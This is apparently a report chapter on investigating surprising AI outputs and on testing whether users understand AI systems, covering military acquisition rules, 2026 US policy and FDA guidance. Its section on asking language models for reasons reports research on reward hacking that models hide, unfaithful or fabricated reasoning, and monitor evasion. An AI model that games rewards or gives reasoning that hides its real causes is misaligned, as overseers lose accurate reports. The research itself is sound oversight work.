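In this invented case, the latest version of the classifier has categories for both buses and troop carriers. On a January morning, it labels a long vehicle on a village road "troop carrier, 0.88". The analyst thinks it is a school bus.

The analyst first postpones the decision by marking the detection "unconfirmed", which keeps both the label and the analyst's own guess out of the commander's report. If the commander needs an answer immediately, the analyst can report a long vehicle of unknown type.

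Next, the analyst checks an independent source. Images from earlier in the week show the vehicle on the same road at the same hour, stopping at each hamlet, and a map shows a school at the end of the route. A second classifier trained on the same images as the first would be a poor check because it might well make the same mistake. The analyst is now fairly sure that the vehicle is a bus and can report it as one, but still doesn't know whether the classifier will make the same mistake tomorrow.

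The analyst then reruns the same image through the same version. A different label would suggest a software fault or a version change between the two runs. The label is unchanged at 0.88, so the error is repeatable.

The next step is to vary the input, one thing at a time:

| Image | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Troop carrier | 0.88 |
| Army trucks parked nearby painted out | Troop carrier | 0.86 |
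| Snow beside the road replaced with bare ground | Troop carrier | 0.87 |
| Snow on the roof replaced with yellow paint | Bus | 0.81 |

The label depends on the roof. An edit can also change a label by making the picture look unnatural, but two of the edits had almost no effect, which makes it less likely that editing alone caused the change.

One image can't establish a pattern, so the analyst compares similar cases. The archive contains 40 confirmed buses, 20 with snowy roofs and 20 with clear roofs. The classifier labelled 13 of the snowy-roofed buses as troop carriers, but only one of the others. Detecting small differences in error rates takes hundreds of cases, but 20 of each are enough to show a gap this large.

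The analyst also checks whether the tests covered conditions like those in the scene. The test report covers snowy roads and buses, but the testers photographed all the buses in summer. Nobody has tested the classifier on snow-covered buses, or perhaps on other snow-covered civilian vehicles.

Finally, the analyst reports the case with the image, the version number, the expected label, the edits and the counts. A tester can repeat the comparison on several hundred vehicles and look for the opposite error, troop carriers labelled as buses, which the analyst could not have found by searching only confirmed buses. The developer can check whether most of the troop carriers in the training data had snow on them, and decide how to correct the model. In the meantime, someone should warn the other analysts.

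| Step | Who does it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the decision | Analyst | Authority to delay, and a way to mark a detection as unconfirmed |
| Check an independent source | Analyst | Other images, maps or reports |
| Rerun | Analyst | The stored image and the version number |
| Vary the input | Analyst for a few simple edits, tester for a controlled series | Permission to probe a copy of the classifier |
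| Compare similar cases | Analyst for a few, tester for hundreds | An archive with confirmed identities |
| Check the tested conditions | Analyst, with a tester's help if the match is unclear | Test results for each condition |
| Report | Analyst | A named person who has to reply |
| Find and correct the cause | Developer | The training data and the model itself |

An analyst who has 300 images to clear can't complete every step for every surprising output. Holding the decision and checking another source are enough to protect that day's report, and the analyst can then pass the case to someone with more time. Woods and Sarter warn that unusual and urgent situations increase the work of monitoring and communicating when people have the least attention to spare. If questioning a tool takes a long time, users will probably skip the investigation when it matters most.

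### Logs and access

Nobody can investigate an output properly unless the organisation kept the evidence. Besides the usual traceability records, such as the version number, the vehicle classifier's log should contain the image, the settings and the scores for all categories. The winning label alone wouldn't show how close the score for "bus" was to the highest score.

*Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a guide to testing military AI, recommends that systems record data about themselves during exercises and missions as well as tests. It also recommends that testers have rights to that data and to the system's decision-making process, because suppliers' proprietary concerns had already made several otherwise transparent systems opaque to testers. The guide argues that testers can't infer how such a black box will behave in scenarios they haven't tried.

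The same problem can stop an inquiry after an accident. Digital forensics researchers at Georgia Tech point out that the techniques for inspecting a failed AI system require its internal data, which the owner of a proprietary system may not give investigators. A buyer can avoid this by securing access to that data in the contract.

If loan officers are allowed to probe the system, the bank should give them a separate copy for their experiments. An officer who changes an applicant's income in the live system to see what happens may leave a false record about a real person.

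### After-action review

Users can also investigate an AI system's decisions as a regular exercise. The US Army devised the after-action review in the mid-1970s to help soldiers learn from training. Dodge and colleagues adapted it for one person assessing an AI agent. A facilitator explains the rules and the agent's objective. For each decision, or short series of decisions, the assessor says what should happen, watches what does happen, suggests why, and records what to change. At the end, the assessor draws lessons from all the decisions. In their first study, assessors suggested reasons for the agent's decisions before they saw its explanation.

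Participants in the two qualitative studies by Dodge and colleagues said the procedure helped them organise their thoughts, but neither study had a comparison group that assessed the agent without it. *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) made that comparison with 65 people who had experience of strategy games but no training in AI. They all watched the same AI player lose a game and saw the same explanation of two of its decisions. The explanation showed the moves the player had considered, what it predicted would follow, and its estimate of each side's chance of winning.

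The explanations contained ten known bugs. In one, the player predicted that its opponent would have two new fighters of a certain type in the next round, although the opponent's only building for producing them could make just one per round.

| | With the review | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten bugs found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that identified a bug | 18% | 12% |

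People who used the review found about three times as large a share of the bugs as people who didn't. Khanna and colleagues describe them as almost six times as likely to find any particular bug, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

This is good evidence that a procedure can make an explanation more useful, since the explanations were identical across groups. But the review group spent significantly more time on the task and had a tool for labelling problems, so the experiment can't show which part of the procedure helped. Khanna and colleagues also exaggerated some of the bugs, because people in the pilot sessions could hardly find them, and trimmed the explanation to a portion that included every bug. Users would probably find fewer bugs in an ordinary system.

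Even with the review, people missed more than three-quarters of the bugs, and most of their reports didn't match a known bug. An organisation that adopts the procedure therefore needs testers to check the reports. The game, like the mazes, made checking unusually easy, because a player who knew the rules could prove a prediction impossible. However, *How Far Are We?* (2023) adapted the method for use outside games, so that software-engineering students could assess ChatGPT's faults.

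### Asking a language model for its reasons

A user surprised by a language model's answer can ask the model to explain it. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. To test whether that text gives the real causes of an answer, researchers have planted a cause and checked whether the model mentions it.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) biased the prompts given to language models, for example by arranging sample questions so that the right answer was always "A". The models then tended to choose "A" on new questions and gave plausible reasons that didn't mention the pattern. Across 13 tasks, biases of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36%.

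Anthropic applied the same idea to models trained to reason at length in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Its researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer when given the hint, that was strong evidence that it had used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it didn't mention the hint, so length is not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

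The researchers also trained models in settings where they could earn rewards by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The models learned to exploit the flaw more than 99% of the time, but in most settings they mentioned doing so in less than 2% of their written reasoning.

These models are old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. The models could also easily use the hints without writing anything down. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* that written reasoning is more informative when a task is too hard for the model to do without it. If a model needs twelve written steps to calculate a borrower's debts, a mistake in the sixth may well explain a wrong total. But a model that only has to recommend approval or refusal can reach the answer first and write the reasons to fit.

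Written reasons can be useful even if they are incomplete. Hong and Roth found in 2026 that they can help people predict a model's other answers. But a user investigating a surprising output should treat them as suggestions to test. Suppose a language model recommends refusing a loan "because of two missed payments", and the loan officer notices that a colleague has written "looks like a refusal to me" in the file. Because a model's answers can vary between runs, the officer runs the file ten times with the comment and ten times without it. If the model recommends refusal nine times with the comment and twice without it, the comment probably influenced the recommendation, even though it never appears in the model's reasons.

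### Tracing circuits

Developers can also look for causes inside the model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum, another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it described the usual school method of adding the 6 and the 9, carrying the 1, and adding the tens.

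To trace such paths, the researchers built a more readable substitute for parts of the model and mapped which features influenced which. They then tested the map by changing features inside the original model. For example, they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This is the same kind of experiment as changing the roof of the bus, but inside the network.

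Tracing can also reveal reasoning that a model has made up to fit an answer. When the researchers gave the model a hard calculation and suggested a result, it worked backwards from the suggestion to find an intermediate step that would lead to that result. Read on their own, the model's written steps looked like an honest attempt at the calculation.

Tracing is not yet a practical tool for users. It gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even a short prompt could take an expert hours. It also requires access to the model's parameters, which many suppliers keep secret. A loan officer with ten minutes per file will learn more by rerunning the file without the colleague's comment. Once enough officers have reported that such comments affect the model, a developer could use tracing to investigate why.

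### Agents and faults outside the model

The cause of a surprising output may lie outside the model, especially if the system is an agent, which carries out a series of steps using other software. In *AIFaultBench*, Shah, Rahman and Khomh (2026) collected 770 real bugs from 105 AI software projects and noted that failures can involve interactions among code, models, data, hardware and other software the system depends on. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026), which drew on 13,602 documented faults in 40 agentic systems, found that weak error handling and limited logging could make simple programming mistakes hard to diagnose.

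Suppose an AI agent at a bank reports the wrong income for an applicant because a file converter has swapped two columns of a table. The model may have reasoned correctly from the table it received, so neither its written reasoning nor a trace of its circuits would reveal the fault. A log of each tool's inputs and outputs would let the officer or a tester find the step where the figure changed.

Even developers with full access can fail to find a cause. In October 2026, developers reported unintended actions by their own agents that they could not fully explain. Users therefore need to be able to stop an agent before anyone knows why it is misbehaving.

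## Testing user understanding in defence acquisition

Before a system enters service, a buyer can test whether its operators will notice when it goes wrong and whether they will stop it. Armed forces are better placed than most buyers to do this because they already try out new equipment with the troops who will use it. This process, called test and evaluation (T&E), is meant to measure both whether a system works and whether it works for its users. However, Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, observe that testing has concentrated on the machine's performance and reliability and has neglected how operators and machine work together.

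### From requirement to fielding

An American military system begins as a requirement, a statement of something the forces need to be able to do. On 15 January 2026, the Joint Forces Requirement Process replaced JCIDS as the process for approving requirements, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*. A programme manager turns the requirement into a contract and a test strategy.

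During developmental testing, engineers check the system against its specification while the supplier is still building it. In operational testing, an independent agency hands the system to ordinary operators, in conditions as close to real use as it can arrange. The agency judges whether a unit can do its job with the system and keep it running. Some systems also go through live-fire testing, which, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, focuses mainly on potential casualties among users. A senior official then decides whether to field the system. Testing should continue in service, because the system and the conditions change.

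Future users can contribute at every stage. If an analyst helps to write the requirement for the vehicle classifier, the requirement may mention wooded terrain in winter. If analysts first see the classifier in operational testing, the supplier has already chosen the training images and designed the screen, and changing either is expensive. A report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, recommended that the Defense Department and the military services revise their test policies to involve testers when planning an acquisition and to collect users' views throughout. The department fully agreed with seven of the report's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five, and rejected one.

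Anything the requirement leaves out is hard to test for later, and the word "explainable" alone gives a tester little to go on.

### What American testers must evaluate

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) gives testers more guidance. It covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and took effect on 9 December 2024 together with its parent, *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), which covers such testing for defence systems in general. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Pentagon official who oversees operational testing, issued both.

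The manual lists things to evaluate about people and machines working together. The tests in the right-hand column are invented examples of what four of these items could mean for the vehicle classifier.

| What testers must evaluate | A possible test |
|---|---|
| How far users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves its expected performance envelope | Before the label appears, analysts say whether they expect it to be right. Some scenes are at night, which the supplier never tested |
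| Whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm to the mission | Testers insert false detections and record who notices, how fast, and what they do next |
| Whether there is confidence between user and system, including the user's ability to interpret its decisions | Analysts estimate how many of the next 100 labels will be right, in woods and on roads |
| Whether instructions and resources are good enough | Analysts work with the supplier's handbook and no other help |

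The "envelope" is the range of conditions in which the system should perform as expected. The manual's most valuable feature is its description of what happens outside that range, because test scores are least informative there and the user's judgement matters most.

The manual's wording has some weaknesses. It sets no pass marks, so a programme can find that users predict the system poorly and still field it. It defines interpretability as "the degree to which decisions made by the model can be interpreted by humans", without specifying whether the humans are analysts or engineers. The item on confidence is worse, because a tester who checks only whether users have confidence will give good marks to analysts who trust the classifier too much. "Workload" in the manual's list means how much work the *system* can handle. The operator's own workload is covered elsewhere, in a call for cognitive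 and physiological assessments.

Other parts of the manual make it easier to test users honestly. Testers must keep an independent set of test data that developers never see, including examples unlike the training data. They must also help programme managers obtain contractual access to the trained model and its training data. The test strategy must include a plan for monitoring the system in service and identifying changes that may require further testing.

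### Exclusions, waivers and changes

The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as the vehicle classifier did. It doesn't apply to generative AI, to reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and reward) or to "other advanced types of AI". DOT&E planned to update it when test procedures for these matured. The exclusion is not entirely consistent, since test plans must also allow for "hallucinations", which the glossary defines as a fault in generated content. Testers must examine whether analysts can predict what the vehicle classifier will do, but if a language model then summarises the detections for a commander, the manual doesn't require anyone to examine whether the commander can tell a sound summary from an invented one.

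The Defense Acquisition University log shows no change to the parent instruction between December 2024 and early April 2026. A change to the manual itself would appear in *DoW Issuances*, the Department of War's official list of its instructions and manuals. A drafter should check that list before citing the manual in a contract.

A programme can also get an exemption from a rule without any change to the rule's text. DOT&E can approve exceptions for the systems it oversees, and since January 2026 a separate board has been able to waive any requirement that doesn't come from a statute. The manual's questions about users appear to fall into that category, because the department, not Congress, wrote them. The order that created the board doesn't require it to publish its waivers, so an unamended manual doesn't prove that a particular system went through the tests.

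### Guidance on how to run the tests

The manual leaves most of the method to the tester. In 2024, the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) published non-binding guidance that is more practical. The CDAO also gave the example of the operator who believes that a classifier can answer "I don't know".

Its central advice on explanations is to measure their effect on mission performance. For the vehicle classifier, testers would compare analysts working with and without heat maps, counting the false reports that reach a commander and the launchers that analysts miss, and timing the work. Suppose that analysts with heat maps do better in a quiz about the classifier but get through 200 images in a shift instead of 300. Testers who relied on the quiz alone would judge the heat maps a success, even though the last 100 images, and any launchers in them, would wait until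 the next day.

The CDAO also advises testers to calibrate trust rather than simply build it, which corrects the manual's loose item on confidence. It recommends combining observations of behaviour, surveys and interviews. Each can expose something the others miss. Testers may observe an analyst accepting a false detection scored at 0.93. She may report on a questionnaire, such as the Trust of Automated Systems Test, that she understands the classifier well. It might take an interview to reveal that she took 0.93 for the probability that the vehicle was hostile.

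Two guidebooks from 2025 move some of this work earlier, into developmental testing. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) lists calibrated trust and human-systems integration among the areas where testing is critical to avoid expensive rework. Developers repeatedly revise an AI system, and planners revise how they intend to use it, so both need early results. If testers discover in the second month that analysts ignore the score beside each label, the supplier can still redesign the screen.

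The guidebook also covers explanation methods, model cards and data cards. A data card is the equivalent of a model card for a dataset. It records where the data came from, how people labelled it and what it is for. The manual requires both cards in the test strategy. For the vehicle classifier, a good data card would show that most training images depict dry, open country in summer, and that alone would be enough for a tester to choose snowy woods for the first trial.

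Explanation methods can also suggest what to test, even if they don't help an analyst who has 300 images to review. A contract should therefore specify separately which explanations the testers need and which the users need.

For autonomous systems, the Department of Defense's *DTE of AS Guidebook* (2025) adds "cognitive instrumentation", which in practice means recording what the software perceived and how it chose what to do. These records let a tester distinguish a drone that turned back because it detected an obstacle from one that turned back because it lost its position. The guidebook also recommends assurance cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is fit for a given use. It further recommends certifying systems task by task, so a classifier might be approved to find vehicles in open country long before it is approved to name them in forests. Task-by-task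 certification gives users a simple kind of boundary awareness, provided that they, and not just the programme office, receive the list of approved tasks.

### The British alternative

JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's 2024 policy on dependable AI, requires people to have an understanding of AI that suits their roles. An analyst using a vehicle classifier, for example, would need to know where false detections are common. A technician would need to know how to tell a camera fault from a classifier fault, and a commander would need to know how far to rely on a report.

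Where nobody can explain a system's individual decisions, JSP 936 relies on testing the whole system. This lets suppliers be more candid than they could be if asked for explanations that the technology can't supply. A British supplier can admit that no faithful explanation exists and offer test results, whereas an American supplier whose customer must evaluate "interpretability" has a reason to add a plausible heat map to a deep network, whether or not the map is faithful.

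What system-level testing can show depends on whether the system includes the analyst. Tests of the camera and software alone show how often the classifier is wrong, but not whether anyone will notice. Tests that include the analyst show whether false detections get past the analyst to the commander, and an explanation is one possible means of stopping them. Wood's argument that operators need familiarity more than explanations supports including the analyst, because testing the equipment alone cannot show whether operators have that familiarity.

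Even with the wider definition, a trial covers only the conditions that the testers arranged. Adding the American question about behaviour outside the envelope to a British test plan would address that limitation. Considering users' roles, as the British do, would clarify which "humans" the American definition of interpretability refers to.

### Rewriting the clause

Many contracts contain a clause such as "The system shall provide explanations understandable to end users." A supplier can satisfy it with a heat map and a survey in which analysts rate the heat map as clear. For the vehicle classifier, a buyer could replace it with something like this:

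1. The government will choose analysts at random from the units that are due to receive the classifier. They will have completed the standard one-day course and will have no other connection with the supplier.
2. Each analyst will judge 100 detections at normal working pace, in images that neither the analyst nor the supplier has seen. Half the images will show conditions that the model card lists as untested or weak.
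3. Twenty of the 100 detections will be false. An analyst passes by rejecting at least 16 of them while discarding or deferring no more than four of the 80 true ones.
4. A second group, assigned at random, will judge the same detections with labels and scores but no explanations.
5. The results must support, with 95% confidence, a pass rate above 80% among all analysts with this training. The government will buy the explanation feature only if the group that had it does better by a margin fixed in advance.
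6. The supplier will announce every new version. If a version changes more than 2% of the labels on a reference set of images, or if the unit receives a new sensor or moves to new terrain, the government will repeat the test with fresh images.

The pass marks are a matter of judgement, and a buyer who fears missed launchers more than false reports would set them differently. Without the limit on deferring, an analyst could pass by marking every detection "unconfirmed".

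The planted faults should be real mistakes that the classifier made on other images of the same kind. An invented fault, such as a box labelled "tank" around an empty field, tests only whether analysts can recognise a field. Deciding how often to plant faults is harder. Analysts who meet a false detection in every fifth image will probably look more carefully than they would in ordinary work, where false detections may be much rarer. At a rate of one in 50, a test would need 1,000 detections to include 20 false ones, which is more than three shifts' work at 300 detections a shift. A reasonable compromise is to run the test with frequent faults before fielding and plant occasional faults in daily work afterwards, with a safeguard that keeps them out of real reports.

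Including a group without explanations lets the buyer tell whether good results come from the heat maps or the training. If both groups do equally well, the buyer can drop the heat maps and keep the training. If neither does well, the problem lies elsewhere, perhaps in the pace of work, and the buyer should not accept the classifier for that job until that is fixed.

A supplier may fairly object that it can't control how well the government's analysts perform. The contract can partly address this by letting the supplier design the course and see the results for each type of image. The supplier could also insist on a minimum level of experience, as long as the units that receive the classifier will meet it too.

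Analysts who have been using the old version are the representative group for a retest after an update, because newcomers don't have the same habits to unlearn.

### How many analysts

The smallest trial that could meet the standard in the fifth clause has 14 analysts, all of whom pass. To see why, suppose that the true pass rate is only 80%. The chance that 14 analysts chosen at random would all pass is then

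0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.044

or 4.4%. If the true rate were lower than 80%, the chance would be smaller still. A perfect result would therefore be a surprise, with odds of less than one in 20, unless the true rate were above 80%. Testers describe this as 95% confidence. With 13 analysts, the chance is 0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055, just over the 5% limit, so 13 out of 13 is not enough.

In general, for a trial with no failures, the smallest number that supports a true rate above *p* is the first whole number *n* for which

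pⁿ ≤ 0.05

This gives 29 analysts for a rate above 90% and 59 for a rate above 95%. Raising a contract's standard from 80% to 95% more than quadruples the number of analysts needed.

A trial needs at least 14 analysts to give 95% confidence that more than 80% of all analysts would pass, and with only 14, every one of them must pass. That makes 14 a poor choice for a supplier with a good product, because even if 90% of all analysts would pass, the chance that all 14 do is only 23%. Larger trials can reach the same confidence with some failures.

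| Analysts tested | Failures allowed | Chance of success if the true pass rate is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 23% |
| 22 | 1 | 34% |
| 30 | 2 | 41% |
| 50 | 5 | 62% |
| 100 | 13 | 88% |

A buyer who can spare only 14 analysts for the trial will therefore reject most classifiers that deserve to pass. Repeating the trial until a classifier passes would defeat the purpose of testing, since a bad classifier would eventually pass too.

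All these figures assume independent trials, meaning that one result doesn't make another more or less likely. Fourteen correct judgements by the same analyst aren't independent. Suppose that 60% of analysts have learned to reject all detections among dark tree trunks in snow, while the other 40% never reject them. If one analyst picked at random judges 14 such detections, the chance of a perfect score is 60%, and the result mostly depends on which analyst the tester picked. If 14 different analysts judge one each, the chance of a perfect score is 0.6¹⁴, or less than one in 1,000.

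Real analysts are less extreme, and a standard approximation shows how much their repeated judgements are worth:

effective trials = total trials ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here *m* is the number of judgements per analyst, and ρ, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how alike one analyst's results are. If ρ is 0.5, the 14 judgements by one analyst are equivalent to about two independent ones, and 140 judgements, ten from each of 14 analysts, are equivalent to about 25. The rewritten clause therefore turns each analyst's 100 judgements into a single pass or fail and counts analysts rather than judgements.

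Analysts can lose their independence in other ways, such as conferring during a break or learning from the same unusually gifted instructor. Similarly, if all the planted faults come from images taken on a single flight over one forest, the trial shows only that analysts can cope with images of that forest.

Comparing groups takes more analysts than testing them against a pass mark. By the formula used earlier for comparing two error rates, telling a pass rate of 90% from one of 70% takes about 59 analysts in each group. Testers can use fewer if they compare the number of faults each analyst caught, because a count carries more information than a pass or fail. They can also have each analyst judge half the images with explanations and half without, in random order. This lets them compare each analyst's results under both conditions, though anything the analyst learns from the explanations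 may affect how he judges the images without them. Testers can accept a classifier after a trial with only 14 analysts, but a trial that small usually can't establish whether the heat maps helped.

### American policy in 2026

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration now calls the Defense Department, issued a new AI strategy on 9 January 2026. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release and to make this a primary criterion for buying them. He listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate, and directed the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a Barrier Removal Board that would meet monthly and could waive non-statutory requirements. The Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him as saying that such barriers "are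 now treated as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

One project in the strategy, GenAI.mil, gives three million military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models. These are largely the generative systems that the 2024 manual leaves out. The department's most specific rules about user understanding therefore apply to image classifiers and similar tools, and the manual has no comparably detailed rules for the systems that most staff will use.

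Under the strategy, the CDAO is to track how much people use each system and how it affects missions, and future funding decisions are to rest mainly on those figures. Usage is a poor guide to calibrated trust, because it also rises when people accept outputs they should have doubted. Mission impact is a better measure, provided someone later counts the errors that users missed.

Hegseth also gave the CDAO 90 days to establish benchmarks for "model objectivity" as another primary criterion. The strategy objects to ideological tuning that interferes with "objectively truthful responses" but gives no method for judging whether a response is objective. Any such benchmarks would test the model, not its users. A model could score well and still produce a slanted summary of a border clash that the benchmarks didn't cover, and an officer would have had no practice in recognising the slant.

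The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) followed in June. It has the same emphasis on speed, but it also makes "assurance" one of four pillars of policy. National-security agencies must test the AI they adopt and ensure that it is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Robustness includes performance outside the intended operating conditions, and controllability means being able to monitor and correct a system. The memorandum contains nothing about explanations, but it calls for a curriculum to train staff in what AI can and can't do.

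Two of the memorandum's provisions could support the kind of test described above. First, agencies must make sure that no company can materially modify a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval, so a buyer can retest after each significant update. Second, the defence and intelligence agencies had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, so the methods were due in early October. White House officials review them before any publication, and some may be classified. An update to Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons, was due in early September.

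### The people who do the testing

Rules on testing need staff to apply them. On 14 October 2026, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reported on how the department was carrying out "Responsible AI", its programme for making AI safe and trustworthy enough that troops will adopt it quickly. The CDAO leads this work, and its Responsible AI Division was supposed to build trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) summarises the main findings. The office had filled three of its ten authorised posts for the mission by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan were incomplete in April. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told GAO that other work, including guidance on generative AI, had taken priority.

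GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), four respondents reported that none of their project's requirements matched the department's Responsible AI principles, and three weren't sure whether anyone would continuously monitor the outputs. These responses show that a project can start without requirements that a tester could use, but the department had reported 378 AI projects by February, so ten selected cases can't establish how common such gaps are.

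The CDAO has also lost some independence. It used to report to the deputy secretary, but since August 2025 it has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering, whom Hegseth told to set up the Barrier Removal Board.

DOT&E, which wrote the 2024 manual, has also shrunk. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that in May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by statute and to cut its civilian staff. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that it lost nearly 100 civilian posts. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that staffing had recovered to 45 positions by September 2025. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they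 could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. An overstretched office is likely to lack the expertise to check whether a trial used enough analysts and whether they were representative.

### Speed against testing

The argument for speed is that delay also leads to deaths. Military Times reports that Hegseth said in November 2025, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." A unit that waits a year for a better classifier spends that year with a worse one, or with none, while its opponent may not be waiting. The January strategy goes further, claiming that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

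Two further arguments for speed concern users directly, and they give some support to the strategy's preference for continuous experiments in the field. Operators who use a system in real work give feedback within days, and a formal trial can't reproduce everything that work involves. By the time a long trial ends, the supplier may also have replaced the version tested.

Supporters of more testing deny that the two aims conflict. Oliverio quotes Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who argues that "Responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". Daniels adds that good testing helps operators understand a system's strengths and limitations. GAO presents responsible development as a way for troops to adopt AI quickly and confidently. The experience of the Patriot crews in Iraq supports their view, since they had a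 highly effective system but little training in when to doubt it.

Field feedback, however, covers only the errors that users noticed. An afternoon of testing with planted faults reveals more about the errors users miss than months of field comments.

Whether to field a given update at once depends on how many false detections it makes and how many of those analysts catch, so neither side's general case settles it. Suppose the current vehicle classifier makes 1,000 false detections a month, and analysts who know its usual errors catch 80% of them. The other 200 reach commanders. A new version makes only 600 false detections, but they occur where analysts don't expect them, and analysts catch half. Commanders then receive 300, so their reports are worse even though the classifier is more accurate. If analysts caught 75% of the new version's errors, only 150 would reach commanders, and each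 month of delay would let through 50 more false detections than fielding the update.

The break-even point in this example is two-thirds. If the analysts are above it, the unit should field the update immediately and improve the training later. If they are below it, it should keep the old version until they have learned the new one. A trial with planted faults can show whether the analysts are above or below the break-even point, but the supplier's accuracy figures can't.

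Such a trial could fit within 30 days if the department prepared for it. Each analyst needs a day of training and perhaps half a day of judging. Most of the delay would come from finding analysts, collecting images with confirmed identities and agreeing on pass marks. A test agency could do all of this before the update arrived, but it would need a standing pool of analysts and a sealed archive large enough to supply fresh images for each trial.

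User understanding is harder to test for general-purpose models, because three million people will use them for too many tasks for any agency to run a separate trial of each. The department would have to test users on the tasks where an unnoticed error would do the most damage, such as summarising intelligence for a strike.

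## Explanation and validation in medicine, aviation, credit and EU law

Civilian regulators can rarely order a trial like the one in the rewritten defence contract, because they don't buy the systems or employ the people who use them. They work through manufacturers, hospitals, airlines and banks. Many of their rules also protect people who never use the software, such as someone refused a loan. For that person the aim is contestability, the ability to dispute a decision with some chance of changing it. An explanation can help with that even if it doesn't improve the loan officer's judgement.

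### Medicine: advice a doctor can check

The US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 contains an explanation requirement that is unusually clear about its purpose. The Act excludes some software that advises clinicians from the legal definition of a medical device, and so from device regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), if the software meets four conditions. The first, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) sets out, is that it must not analyse medical images or signals. The second and third are that it must work with medical information and support a health professional's decisions. The fourth, which the law firm Hooper Lundy quotes, is that the professional must be able to "independently review the basis" of the recommendations, so that they are not meant to "rely primarily" on the software.

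Suppose a program recommends an antibiotic dose from a patient's weight, allergies and kidney function. A doctor who can see which kidney test result the program used, and its date, may notice that the result is three months old. The models that misled clinicians in Jabbour's trial could not have qualified for the exemption, because they analysed x-rays.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's reading of the four conditions. The FDA revised it on 6 January 2026 and replaced that version on 29 January, according to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). As the National Law Review summarises it, the FDA recommends that clinicians receive:

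- the product's intended use, including its intended users and patients
- the medical information it needs as input
- a plain-language account of how its developers built and validated the algorithm
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including what is not known

Most of this information describes the product, its data and the patient, and a clinician can use it without knowing how the algorithm calculates its output.

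Two of the revisions affect reliance. The FDA used to expect exempt software to offer a list of options, but Hooper Lundy reports that the agency will now tolerate a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate. A list at least makes the doctor choose, though it is a poor safeguard if padded with treatments nobody would pick. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA also now treats time-critical use as a reason to doubt that a clinician can review the basis of a recommendation. According to a second article in the National Law Review, the agency will also consider how automated the software is. The concern about urgency fits the maze experiments, where an explanation helped only if checking it took little effort. But the FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical", so a developer of software for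 emergency departments has to guess what counts.

A serious weakness of the condition is that it depends on what the software is *intended* to enable. A product that meets it is not a device and needs no FDA clearance, so nobody has to show that doctors actually review the basis of its advice. In most of the reliance experiments, people who could have examined an explanation accepted wrong answers anyway. A hospital could test its own doctors by planting out-of-date kidney results in practice cases and counting how many doctors notice.

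Software that fails any of the four conditions is usually a device, and device manufacturers face more demanding checks. In 2024 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published transparency principles for devices that use machine learning. The principles call on manufacturers to clearly communicate a device's intended use, development and performance to the people who need the information. They call for explaining the device's logic only when it is available, so a manufacturer can follow them with an opaque model. The principles aren't binding and don't include a test of whether people understand the information.

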